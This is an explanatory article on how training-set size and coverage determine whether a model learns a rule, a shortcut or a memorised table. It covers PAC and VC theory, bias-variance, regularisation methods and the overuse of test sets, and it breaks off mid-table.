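# Training-data size and the risk that a model memorises answers instead of learning the task

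## What a model can learn from a set of examples

Machine learning gets a computer to do a task without anyone writing down how to do it. Programmers collect examples of the task, each an input paired with its right answer, and run a procedure that adjusts a general-purpose formula until it reproduces those answers. The adjusted formula is the model. People already have the answers to the examples, so they want the model to give correct answers for new inputs, which researchers call generalisation.

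A model can reproduce every example and still be useless on new inputs. It may have learned the rule its designers had in mind (the intended rule) or an easier cue that happens to give the same answers on the examples (a shortcut), or it may only have stored the answers, like a lookup table (a memorising solution). The number and variety of examples strongly affect which of these the model learns.

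### Fitting a formula to ten sums

Take the task of adding two digits. There are 100 possible pairs and 19 possible answers, 0 to 18. Suppose the training set, meaning the examples available to the procedure, holds only the ten pairs whose second digit is 3: 0+3=3, 1+3=4, and so on up to 9+3=12. A very small model for the task could compute

answer = w₁ × (first digit) + w₂ × (second digit) + c

The numbers w₁, w₂ and c are the parameters, which training can change. Training also needs a loss, which is a score for how wrong the current parameters are. Here the loss can be the average squared difference between the model's output and the right answer. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss and how steeply, then moves the parameter a little that way. A neural network is a much larger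 formula, built from layers of weighted sums with simple non-linear operations between them, but it is trained in the same way.

Since the second digit is always 3, the small model fits all ten examples perfectly whenever w₁ = 1 and 3w₂ + c = 3. Many settings do this, including w₂ = 1 and c = 0, which is true addition, and w₂ = 0 and c = 3, which adds 3 to the first digit and ignores the second. If all three parameters start at zero, gradient descent reaches neither of these. Each step moves w₂ three times as far as c, so training ends at w₂ = 0.9 and c = 0.3. When its output is rounded to the nearest whole number, this formula gives the right sum for every second digit up to 7 and a sum that is one too low for 9. For 8, the output is exactly halfway between the right sum and the whole number below it. If c starts at 3 instead, the same training on the same examples ends at exactly "add 3".

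*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary. The training error is the fraction of training examples that the model gets wrong. The true risk is the probability that it gets a fresh, randomly picked example wrong. Nobody can compute the true risk directly, so practitioners estimate it with the test error, which is the fraction the model gets wrong among examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the training data and on fresh data. "Add 3" has a training error of zero but is wrong on 90 of the 100 possible pairs.

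### The learned program

People often describe a trained network as a program that nobody wrote. Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017) compares the dataset and the rough design of the network to source code, which training compiles into the finished program. The comparison is fairly literal, because each setting of the parameters fixes one function from inputs to answers, and running the network computes that function.

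*Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reserves the word "program" for a solution composed of simple pieces that each handle only a few inputs. A single piece that took in all the inputs at once would just be a lookup table.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public challenge to build the smallest transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers. The smallest trained entry on his leaderboard has 62 parameters and got all 10,000 held-out test sums right. Sixty-two parameters can't store the answers for all 10²⁰ possible pairs, so the model must have learned a method for adding. The leaderboard also lists a network with only 10 parameters, whose author set them by hand, which suggests that parameter values that work can exist without gradient descent being able to find them.

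Larger models can combine a general method with memorised answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two results. The last-digit pathway relied on stored sums of single digits, so the general method included a small memorised table. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer.

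### Why the examples do not settle the matter

The three-parameter formula ruled out almost every possible function before training began. Without that restriction, a huge number of functions fit the ten sums. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the number as kⁿ⁻ᵐ, where n is the number of possible inputs, k the number of possible answers and m the number of observed examples. For the ten sums this is 19⁹⁰, or about 10¹¹⁵, because each of the 90 unseen pairs can have any of 19 answers. These functions include true addition, "add 3", and a table that holds the ten stored answers and returns 0 for everything else. Nearly all the rest have no pattern.

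Of the functions that fit the ten examples, 19⁸⁹ give 12 for 7+5, and the same number give 4. If we start by treating all functions as equally likely, every answer to every unseen pair still has a probability of 1/19 after ten examples. Results of this kind are called No Free Lunch theorems. *7.6 Limitations*, a section of an online AI textbook, points out that learning is still possible because the functions found in the world are not all equally likely. But something other than the examples has to favour some functions over others.

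That something is the inductive bias, which *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) defines as the assumptions a learning algorithm uses to generalise from limited examples. It can restrict which functions the model can express; for example, no setting of w₁, w₂ and c can reproduce an arbitrary table. It can also be a preference among the functions the model can express, like the one created by starting gradient descent from zero.

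The format of the examples can also affect what a model learns. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), researchers trained a small language model on three-digit addition. With the answers written normally, accuracy levelled off a little above 85%, even with 10,000 examples. With the digits of each answer reversed, the model learned to add almost perfectly from about 2,500 examples. Both formats contain the same information, but a model that produces the last digit first needs only two digits and a carry at each step, whereas the first digit of a sum can depend on every digit of both numbers.

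Preferring the simplest function that fits the examples rules out the patternless tables, and neural networks do lean towards simple functions even before training. This preference helps less against "add 3", which ignores one of its inputs and is simpler than addition by most measures. A deeper problem, which Ebtekar and colleagues point out, is that how simple a function looks depends on the language used to describe it, and for any preference there is some language in which the favoured functions have the shortest descriptions. Past success can't justify a bias from scratch either, because guessing which kind of function will turn up next from the kinds that turned up before is another learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it.

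A bias can be too weak or too strong for the task. Overfitting means fitting the training data in a way that makes performance on new data worse, and the table of ten stored answers is an extreme case. Underfitting means the model cannot fit the training data well. A model that can only return a constant underfits the ten sums, since the answers run from 3 to 12 and any constant matches at most one of them.

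The usual advice is to allow enough flexibility to avoid underfitting and no more, but this does not determine which small family of functions contains the true one. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with the numbers 0 to 18, in arithmetic that wraps around at 19. There are 361 straight-line formulas and 130,321 formulas of degree three or less, so the straight-line family is safer against overfitting. But they also construct a family of 361 cubic formulas, which is just as safe because it is just as small, and it contains a quite different function that passes through the same three observed points. The classical remedies, sample-size bounds and regularisation (changes to training that favour simpler or more stable solutions over an exact fit), also depend on a bias that suits the task.

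### Too few examples, or the wrong ones

The ten sums have two separate defects. They are few enough to store easily, since each answer takes about 4.2 bits and the whole table about 42. They are also unrepresentative, because the second digit in every sum is 3. Changing one defect at a time shows how their effects differ.

| Training set | Stored answers | "Add 3" | True addition |
|---|---|---|---|
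| Ten pairs, second digit always 3 | Fit, with ten entries | Fits | Fits |
| Ten pairs, each with a different second digit | Fit, with ten entries | Wrong on nine | Fits |
| A million different first numbers, each plus 3 | Fit, with a million entries | Fits | Fits |

Ten varied pairs rule out the shortcut, though a table can still hold them. A million sums of the form "something plus 3" would need a very large table, but the shortcut still fits them all. Besides size, which is the number of examples, a training set has coverage, which is how far it includes the kinds of case on which the intended rule and its rivals disagree. No number of further "plus 3" sums would determine the three-parameter formula, but a single extra example such as 2+7=9 is enough, because 3w₂ + c = 3 and 7w₂ + c = 7 hold together only when w₂ = 1 and c = 0.

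Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this distinction into a formula. They model training as a search for the shortest total description of the data. Its length is

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example that the model's imperfect predictions cost. When N is small, L dominates, and they argue that memorising can then be the rational solution, since so few examples do not pay for the description of a structured rule. As N grows, prediction matters more. Suppose the intended rule takes 50 bits more to describe than a shortcut, and the shortcut wastes half a bit per example that the rule does not. The rule wins once there are more than 100 examples. If the shortcut wastes nothing, as "add 3" wastes nothing on sums ending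 in 3, the rule never wins.

The researchers tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell low digits from high ones and the digit's colour was an unreliable clue. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on shape. In a second set-up, the images carried small watermarks that were harder to learn than shape but predicted the label better. Networks with a moderate amount of data relied on shape, and networks with more data switched to the watermarks. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The researchers built these cues themselves, and they say that real cues are seldom so easy to separate. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that more data always helps.

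How much a gap in coverage hurts accuracy depends on the bias. In the experiments with three-digit sums, the researchers left 500 numbers out of the training data altogether, and the model trained on reversed answers still added them correctly. A standard method for filling in a partly empty addition table cannot do this, because an excluded number leaves a whole row and column blank. But the training data still contained each digit of the excluded numbers in every position. When the researchers instead removed the digit 5 from the last position only, accuracy on sums with a 5 there fell from 99.9% to 66%.

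*It Ain't That Bad* (2023) describes a case closer to "add 3". If the highest digit position is always zero in training, the data ensure only that the model learns addition for the lower positions, and a non-zero digit later placed in the highest position has little effect on the output.

### Training, validation and test sets

The standard safeguard is to divide the examples into three sets before training starts. The training set determines the model's parameters. Developers use the validation set to make other choices, such as the size of the network, the length of training, or which of several finished models to keep. They do not use the test set until those choices are final.

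The third set is needed because choosing a model by its validation score is itself a kind of fitting. If we hold back two of the ten sums, 4+3 and 8+3, and generate random functions that fit the other eight, about one in 361 will get both held-back sums right by luck. If we keep generating functions until we find one that does, it will have a perfect validation score but still perform at chance on the 90 pairs with other second digits. A fresh test set containing some of those pairs would reveal this failure.

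Test scores also rest on the assumption that the training and test examples come from the same distribution, meaning that each example is an independent random draw from one fixed source, with the same chances of every kind of case. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. The cases people later give the model may not come from that source. A table of eight stored answers with zeros elsewhere gets 4+3 and 8+3 wrong, so it fails the held-out test. The rule "add 3" gets both right and scores 100%, as true addition does. It fails only on sums with a different second digit, such as 7+5. If people ask for such sums, there has been a distribution shift, a difference between the mix of cases in training and the mix in use. No random split of the ten original sums could have revealed the problem, because they all have the same second digit. To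 find it, someone has to suspect that the second digit matters and collect other sums.

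## 1965 to 2014: how many examples are enough, and the classical remedies

If a model could have matched any set of answers, matching the ones in its training set is no evidence that it has learned the task. The lookup table for the ten sums, for example, would have stored ten wrong answers just as easily. From the 1960s, theorists counted how many different sets of answers a learner could fit, and used that count to work out how many examples are needed before a good fit is evidence of learning.

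### Counting the possible fits

A linear threshold unit is a simple classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. With two inputs, it in effect draws a straight line across a plane and answers "yes" for every point on one side. N points can be labelled "yes" or "no" in 2ᴺ ways. Thomas Cover's *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), a report that preceded his better-known 1965 journal article, gives the number of these labellings that such a unit can reproduce.

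The proof adds points one at a time. Suppose a line already separates the "yes" points from the "no" points, and a new point arrives. If some separating line passes exactly through the new point, nudging that line one way or the other gives the point either label, so the old labelling extends in two ways. If no separating line passes through it, only one label is possible. Counting the labellings that extend in two ways is the same problem with one weight fewer, and repeating the step gives

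number of labellings = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

Here d is the number of adjustable weights, including the threshold, so a line in the plane has d = 3. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The points must not be specially lined up, which in the plane means that no three lie on one line.

| Points | Possible labellings | Labellings a line can reproduce | Share | Of those, share that leave a new point undecided |
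|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 50% | 38% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92 | 9% | 22% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 382 | 0.04% | 10% |

Fitting a line to three labelled points is no evidence that the labels follow a pattern, because some line will fit however the points are labelled. If 20 points were labelled at random, a line would fit them only about once in 2,700 tries, so a fit there is good evidence of a pattern. A linear classifier can fit exactly half of all possible labellings when there are twice as many points as weights, and Cover therefore proposed two points per weight as the classifier's natural capacity.

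The last column is about generalisation. A new point is undecided if two lines that both fit the training points would put it in different categories. For units with many weights, Cover's formula implies that nearly every new point is undecided until there are about two training points per weight. At ten per weight, roughly one in nine still is. These figures assume random labels. Real categories tend to cluster, which makes the task easier, but Cover left clustering out of his analysis.

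### Probably approximately correct

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, defined learning as acquiring a program by any means other than explicit programming. Researchers now call his framework PAC, for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" means that the learned function is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases drawn from the same distribution as the examples. "Probably" means that the learner achieves this accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ, since an unlucky draw of examples can mislead any learner. The learner must do this for every function in a stated class and every distribution of cases, in a reasonable amount of computing time.

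Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn of marbles. If the urn is known to hold only S types, his formula shows that 2 × 100 × (S + ln 100) draws are enough, whatever the proportions, to be 99% confident that the types missing from the sample make up less than 1% of the urn in total. For ten types, that is about 2,900 draws. If every marble is of a different type, a small sample reveals almost nothing about the rest. A model can therefore do well by memorising when the same few inputs keep coming back, and needs a general rule only when new inputs keep appearing.

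*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a half-page argument for how many examples are enough when a learner chooses from a finite set of functions H, of size |H|. The argument applies when the intended rule is in H, the examples contain no errors, and the learner returns a function from H that matches all m examples.

1. Take one bad function, meaning one with a true error above ε. A random example exposes it with probability greater than ε, so it survives one example with probability below 1 − ε.
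2. The examples are independent, so the function survives all m with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. This is at most e^(−εm), because 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε).
3. H contains at most |H| bad functions. The probability that at least one of them survives is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is below |H| × e^(−εm).
4. If |H| × e^(−εm) is at most δ, the learner returns a bad function with probability below δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

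m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs that are 1,000 bits long, and the natural logarithm of that number is 693. Setting ε and δ to 0.01 means the learner must have a 99% chance of being right on 99% of new cases. Adding ln 100, which is 4.6, to 693 and multiplying the sum by 100 gives about 70,000 examples. Cutting the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only about 900 more examples, but halving the allowed error rate, ε, doubles the number needed.

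The 70,000 examples are enough to make any matching program trustworthy, but someone still has to find one, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates are too many to search one by one. Valiant cited cryptography as evidence that this obstacle is real. If a cipher is secure, no feasible computation can work out its encoding function from examples, even though the function is short and quick to run.

### What an empty bound means

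Now let H contain every possible yes-or-no lookup table on 20-bit inputs. There are 2²⁰ inputs, or 1,048,576, and each can have either answer, so there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 tables. The natural logarithm of that number is about 727,000, and the formula gives a sample size of about 73 million examples. This is nearly 70 times the number of inputs, which is possible only because random draws repeat. If all inputs were equally likely, a sample that large would almost certainly include every one of them, leaving no unseen inputs to generalise to.

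The same formula can also be used to calculate the maximum error guaranteed for a given number of examples. For a million random examples, it guarantees an error of at most 73%, while tossing a coin gives an error of 50%. Theorists call a bound like this vacuous because it rules out only error rates worse than chance.

Learning can succeed even when the bound is empty, because the bound covers the worst function that matches the examples and a learner with a suitable inductive bias may pick a much better one. Many large neural networks generalise well despite empty bounds, a puzzle that researchers began to study intensively after 2017. But the counting argument behind the No Free Lunch theorems applies to a learner with no reason to prefer one table over another. Blumer and colleagues use that argument to derive the minimum sample size that any learner needs to succeed on every table and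 every distribution. For the 20-bit tables, it is about a million examples.

Even a bound with a sensible value applies only to cases from the same distribution as the examples. The rule "add 3" satisfies every version of the PAC guarantee as long as the second digit is always 3.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

A straight line has continuous weights, so the class of all lines is infinite and ln |H| gives no usable number. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, avoided this problem by replacing the number of functions with the largest number of different labellings that the functions can produce on r points, which they called the growth function. Cover's formula is the growth function for lines. Vapnik and Chervonenkis drafted their result in 1966 and announced it in 1968, well before Valiant's paper.

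Their proof compares the error on the sample with the error on an imaginary second sample of the same size. Two functions that agree on every point in both samples count as one in this comparison, so even an infinite class has only finitely many distinct behaviours. The argument then proceeds much as in step 3 above, and it succeeds if the growth function is not too large. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that either the class can produce all 2ʳ labellings for every r, or the growth function is at most rⁿ + 1, where n is the smallest number of points on which the class misses a labelling. In the second case, the exponential factor eventually shrinks faster than the growth function grows, so the error on the sample approaches the true error for all the functions at once.

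The largest number of points on which a class can produce every labelling is now called its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is 3 for lines in the plane and 4 for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. Blumer and colleagues proved that a class can be learned to any accuracy, from a number of examples that does not depend on the distribution, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters. Tang's university lecture slides, *Machine Learning* (2026), include the example of the family of sine waves, which has an infinite VC dimension but only one adjustable parameter, the frequency. A neural network with E connections has a VC dimension of at most roughly E log E.

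These general bounds are often far too cautious. Blumer and colleagues give the example of learning what counts as a "medium build" from people's heights and weights, where the true concept is a rectangle. The learner returns the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples, so its only mistakes lie in the four strips between its rectangle and the true one. The total error can exceed the allowed ε only if at least one strip accounts for a quarter of ε or more, and all m examples are unlikely to miss a strip that large. By this argument, about 2,400 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.01, while the general formula for a class of VC dimension 4 requires about 33,000.

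In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1988) reduced the theory to a rule of thumb for neural networks. The number of training examples should be about the number of weights divided by the target error, ε. A network with 10,000 weights and a target error of 1% would need a million examples. The rule leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, and they intended it for the worst case.

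### Learning as compression

The finite-class formula also shows why more data doesn't help a memorising solution. A function that takes b bits to describe belongs to a class of 2ᵇ functions, so it needs about 0.69 × b/ε examples, plus a few more for confidence. A table of m yes-or-no answers takes at least m bits, so it needs at least about 0.69 × m/ε examples. The training set has only m, which is too few for any ε below 0.69. Enlarging the training set enlarges the table by the same factor, so the set is still too small for the guarantee. If a rule's description stays the same length, or grows more slowly than the data, the training set eventually becomes large enough.

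*Occam's razor* (1987), an earlier paper by Blumer and colleagues, built a theory of learning on this fact. It is named after the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Finding the simplest one is often computationally infeasible, but they proved that a nearly minimal one is good enough. In the 1989 version, an "Occam algorithm" is one whose answers fit the data and grow in length more slowly than the data do. Any class with an efficient Occam algorithm is PAC learnable. Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, for classes in which adding a list of exceptions to any function gives another function in the class. In their result, the length of the answer depended on the confidence the user asked for. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed that dependence.

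*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) disputes the idea that mathematics has vindicated Occam's razor, and the derivation above supports the objection. The four steps use only the number of functions in H, and they require choosing H before seeing the data. The guarantee would therefore be the same for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ long, complicated programs as for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ short ones, just as it was the same for the 361 cubic formulas and the 361 straight lines. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* adds that the results assume error-free examples, drawn independently from a single distribution.

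### Bias and variance

Statisticians reached similar conclusions by a different route, which does not require any function to fit the data perfectly. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and training a fresh model on each. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, showed how to split the resulting error in two. For some input, let f be one model's prediction, let A be the average prediction over all the possible training sets, and let g be the best possible prediction. Then

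f − g = (f − A) + (A − g)

Squaring both sides and averaging over training sets removes the cross term, because f − A averages to zero. What remains is

average of (f − g)² = (A − g)² + average of (f − A)²

The first term on the right is the squared bias, where bias means the systematic error that the models share. The second is the variance, which measures how much the prediction depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. Any random noise in the answers adds error that no model can remove. Bias in this sense is related to inductive bias, because strong assumptions that don't suit the task produce systematic error, but the two terms have different meanings.

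Nearest-neighbour prediction shows the trade-off between bias and variance directly. The method stores the whole training set and answers a new input with the average answer of its k closest stored examples. With k = 1, it is a lookup table that also handles new inputs. Geman and colleagues give an example with 100 noisy measurements of a curve, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. With k = 1, each prediction has the full noise of a single measurement, a variance of 0.04. With k = 10, the variance falls to 0.004, but averaging over ten neighbours flattens the curve's peaks and valleys, which adds bias. With k = 100, the method returns the overall average for every input, so the variance is tiny but the answer is nearly useless. The best k lies between these extremes and can grow as the data become denser, because the same number of neighbours then lie closer to the input.

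A flexible learner thus needs more data than a specialised one. Geman and colleagues wrote that "dedicated machines are harder to build but easier to train". Some tasks are easy enough for a flexible method to succeed on a small dataset. They describe a General Motors foundry where engineers had 470 example castings, each with 80 process measurements, and no single measurement predicted which castings would fail. A method that repeatedly splits the data into rectangular cells found settings that cut scrap by more than 75%. For vision and speech, they thought that flexible learning alone would need impossibly large training sets, and they judged the neural networks of the day largely inadequate. They were too pessimistic about networks, which have since become good at both, but right that flexible learners need more data. The later networks used far more of it, along with designs that build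 in assumptions about images and sound.

### Reading a learning curve

In practice, developers can't draw hundreds of fresh training sets to measure bias and variance. They can plot a learning curve instead, which needs far less data. The developer trains the same kind of model on, say, a tenth of the examples, then a fifth, then half, then all of them, and each time plots the error on the training examples and on a fixed validation set.

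Suppose that with 1,000 examples the training error is 2% and the validation error is 20%, and that with 2,000 examples they are 3% and 15%. The wide gap indicates high variance, and the validation error is still falling, so more data of the same kind should help. If instead both errors have settled at about 14%, the model does as badly on examples it has seen as on new ones. More examples will then change little, and the developer needs a more flexible model, better inputs or cleaner answers. However, a plateau applies only to the set-up tested, not to the task in general. In the experiments on three-digit addition, reversing the digits of the answers was enough to get past it.

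A learning curve can show that there are too few examples, but not that the examples leave out part of the task. If the second digit is 3 in every training and validation example, a model that learns only to add 3 will reach zero validation error, just as one that learns addition will.

### The held-out test and its margin of error

The simplest remedy for a misleading fit is the held-out test. It needs no theory of the model's inner workings, and its margin of error comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If a finished model answers n independently drawn questions, the probability that its measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by t or more is at most

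2 × e^(−2nt²)

Setting this to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). For 1,000 questions, that is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points, so a score of 84% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 80% to 88%. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes 4,000 questions, and a margin of one point takes more than 18,000. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true accuracy. For a model with a true accuracy of about 90%, the usual bell-curve approximation gives a narrower margin of about 1.9 points with 1,000 questions.

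The formula for a held-out test does not include the size of the model. A thousand held-out questions are enough to measure the error of one finished model to within the same 4.3 points, even if it has billions of parameters, because nobody used those questions to choose it. If developers keep adjusting the model after seeing its score on the test, the margin no longer holds. Trusting the training error of a straight line in the plane to within 4.3 points, whichever line the learner picks, requires about 127,000 examples under the bound of Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

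The test questions must also be independent of the training examples. If a hospital has ten scans of each patient and splits the scans at random, most patients will appear in both the training and test sets, and a model can score well by recognising patients instead of disease. Splitting by patient prevents this, but no split can expose a shortcut that works throughout the data, as "add 3" does.

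### Cross-validation

Holding out a fifth of a small dataset leaves fewer examples for training and still gives a noisy score. Mervyn Stone and Seymour Geisser worked out the statistical theory of an alternative, cross-validation, in the mid-1970s. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the examples into k equal parts, trains k models, each on all the parts but one, and tests each model on the part left out of its training. Every example is used once for testing and k − 1 times for training. Typical values of k are 5 and 10. Geman and colleagues show an early use, from 1975, in which cross-validation automatically chose how much to smooth a curve through 100 noisy points.

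With only ten sums, the developer can leave out one at a time. As with a single held-out test, the lookup table fails and "add 3" passes.

The cross-validation score describes a training procedure rather than a particular model, since it averages over k models that each saw slightly less data than the final one will. Computing it takes k training runs, which is why developers of very large models rarely use it. The examples must also be interchangeable. With daily sales figures, a random split would let a model train on Thursday's sales and be tested on Wednesday's, though in use it will only have past data.

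### Early stopping

Held-out scores detect overfitting, while other remedies try to prevent it by changing the training. Several were in common use by the 1990s, and the monthly guide to neural networks that Sarle maintained for an internet newsgroup had separate entries on early stopping, weight decay and training with added noise.

In early stopping, the developer checks the validation error at intervals during training and keeps the parameters from the point where it was lowest. Gradient descent usually starts with small weights and needs many steps to build up large ones. A network with small weights computes a smooth, simple function, so the network moves through simple functions before complicated ones. Stopping early keeps it from reaching the complicated functions that fit noise.

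Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000), in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, tested this explanation on a network that learned to pronounce English text. They trained networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units, the internal elements that compute intermediate values, and saved the best version of each. Then they trained a network with 800 hidden units and compared its outputs with those of the saved networks after every pass through the data. The large network's outputs were closest first to those of the 10-unit network, then to those of the 25-unit network, and so on in order of size, so stopping its training at the right moment gives roughly what a smaller network would have learned.

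Across seven tasks with 100 to 1,000 training examples each, the largest networks had up to about 100,000 parameters. With early stopping, oversized networks did worse than smaller ones on only three of the tasks, and only slightly. Making a network slightly too small did more harm than making it far too large. These results were hard to reconcile with the rule that the number of examples should be the number of weights divided by ε, which is always more than the number of weights. Small networks could also overfit if they were trained for too long. On one test problem, conjugate gradient, a faster training method, reached a lower training error than ordinary gradient descent but overfitted much more.

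Early stopping works when the network learns the intended pattern first and the chance details of the training set later. If the network learns an easy shortcut first, stopping early preserves it. A small validation set also makes it hard to choose when to stop, because the validation error jumps up and down during training and its lowest point may be due to chance.

### Weight decay

Instead of stopping before the weights grow, developers can charge for their size. Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, which becomes

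loss + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step of gradient descent, the penalty shrinks every weight by a small fixed percentage, and a weight stays large only if the examples keep pushing it up. A weight that serves many examples gets a steady push. One that serves a single odd example gets a weak one and tends to fade. Statisticians had used the same penalty since at least 1970 under the name of ridge regression, and Anders Krogh and John Hertz analysed its effect on the generalisation of neural networks in the early 1990s. Theoretical work that Caruana and colleagues cite supports the idea, with bounds that depend on the size of a network's weights and not on how many there are.

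In the formula for the ten sums, the effect of weight decay depends on which parameters are penalised. A very weak penalty on all three selects, among the settings that fit the sums perfectly, the one with the smallest sum of squares. This is w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the same setting that gradient descent reaches from zero, with a sum of squares of 1.9. True addition has 2 and "add 3" has 10, so weight decay strongly disfavours "add 3" but selects a setting close to addition rather than addition itself. Many practitioners exempt the constant c from the penalty, sensibly, because penalising it doesn't make the function any smoother. Here the exemption is harmful, because the setting with the smallest penalty is now w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and c = 3, which is exactly "add 3".

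Weight decay assumes that the intended rule has small weights, and the examples can't confirm that assumption for inputs they don't cover. The penalty's strength, λ, is also the same for all inputs, but Caruana and colleagues point out that a model can overfit in one region of its inputs while it underfits in another. Developers usually choose λ by validation or cross-validation, so the choice doesn't account for problems that those methods miss.

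### Dropout

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 and published a fuller account in 2014. At each training step, dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, often half of the hidden ones, and updates only the parameters still in use. After training, all the units are on, and their outputs are scaled down so that the totals match those during training.

Suppose a network stores the answer to one odd example in ten particular units, all of which must be active to produce it. If dropout switches off half of the units at random, all ten are active in only one training step out of 1,024 on average. The stored answer fails in the other steps, so gradient descent pushes the network towards something more robust, such as features that are each useful by themselves. Dropout can also be seen as training an enormous number of smaller networks that share their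 weights, then using something close to their average. Averaging reduces variance, as it does for nearest neighbours.

Dropout discourages solutions that fail when some units are removed, but some memorising solutions survive this. A large enough network can store several copies of an answer in different units. Shortcuts often survive dropout best, because a cue such as an object's colour is easy to detect and many units can encode it at once. Dropout also slows training and worsens any existing underfitting.

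### Data augmentation

The remaining remedy, data augmentation, changes the examples. Developers alter copies of the training inputs in ways that shouldn't change the right answer, and keep the original answers. A photograph of a cat, for example, still shows a cat after someone mirrors it or trims its edges. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained their influential 2012 image classifier on random crops and mirror images, multiplying the nominal number of training images by 2,048. Adding a little random noise to the inputs, the "jitter" in Sarle's guide, applies the same principle. The answer must stay the same in a small neighbourhood around each example, so the model's output can't swing wildly between one example and the next.

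Augmented copies are not independent examples, so they don't count towards the m in a PAC bound. A mirrored photo of a cat, for instance, adds no information about dogs. But augmentation adds human knowledge about the task, which can give it a power that the other remedies lack. Suppose someone knows that the order of addition doesn't matter and adds a swapped copy of each of the ten sums: 3+0=3, 3+1=4, and so on up to 3+9=12. The second digit now varies, so "add 3" gets nine of the ten swapped sums wrong, and the only setting of the three-parameter formula that fits all the sums is true addition.

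The knowledge has to be correct and concern the right feature. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes a 9, so a developer who rotates digits freely teaches the model false answers. Mirroring photographs doesn't stop a model from recognising cows by the grass they usually stand on, because the mirrored cow is still on grass. The ten sums also contain no evidence that swapping the numbers keeps the answer the same. If the task had been subtraction, swapping would have given nine wrong examples out of ten.

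## 2015 to 2019: whether a shared test set wears out

The margin of error on a held-out test is valid only if nobody has used the test questions to choose the model. Researchers have broken this condition for decades by comparing their models on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of training and test examples with an agreed way of scoring. According to *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations. The chapter also quotes a 1973 textbook that warned against "training on the testing data". A developer who repeatedly changes a model and keeps the changes that raise its test score is fitting the model to the test questions by hand. This can happen even if the test questions never enter the training data, which would be a separate problem.

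### Fixed models and adaptive choices

Suppose developers settle on k models before anyone scores them on n test questions. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that any one score is off by ε or more. For the probability that at least one of the k scores is off by that much, the limit is k times as large:

2k × e^(−2nε²)

Setting this bound to 0.05 gives a margin of error of ε = √(ln(40k) / (2n)) for k models tested on n questions. The margin grows slowly with the number of models because k appears only inside a logarithm. With 1,000 questions, it is 4.3 percentage points for one model, 7.3 for a thousand and 9.4 for a million.

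This calculation fails if developers choose later models in response to earlier scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this with a method that needs no training data or knowledge of the task. The test has n yes-or-no questions, and the participant sees only the total scores.

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that scored above one half.
3. For each question, submit the majority answer among the lists that remain.

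By luck, a random list's score usually differs from one half by something like 0.5/√n. The lists that survive step 2 are on average 0.4/√n above one half, which is only 1.3 points on a test of 1,000 questions. But about k/2 lists have this small advantage, and voting adds the advantages together. Among m independent voters who are each right with probability 1/2 + γ, the majority is right with probability of about 1/2 + 0.8 × γ × √m, as long as the advantage is small. Putting in γ = 0.4/√n and m = k/2 gives an expected score of roughly

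1/2 + 0.23 × √(k/n)

The table shows the result for 1,000 questions, using the full bell-curve calculation where the advantage is no longer small.

| Number of models or lists (k) | Margin for k models fixed in advance | Test score of the majority vote | Its accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
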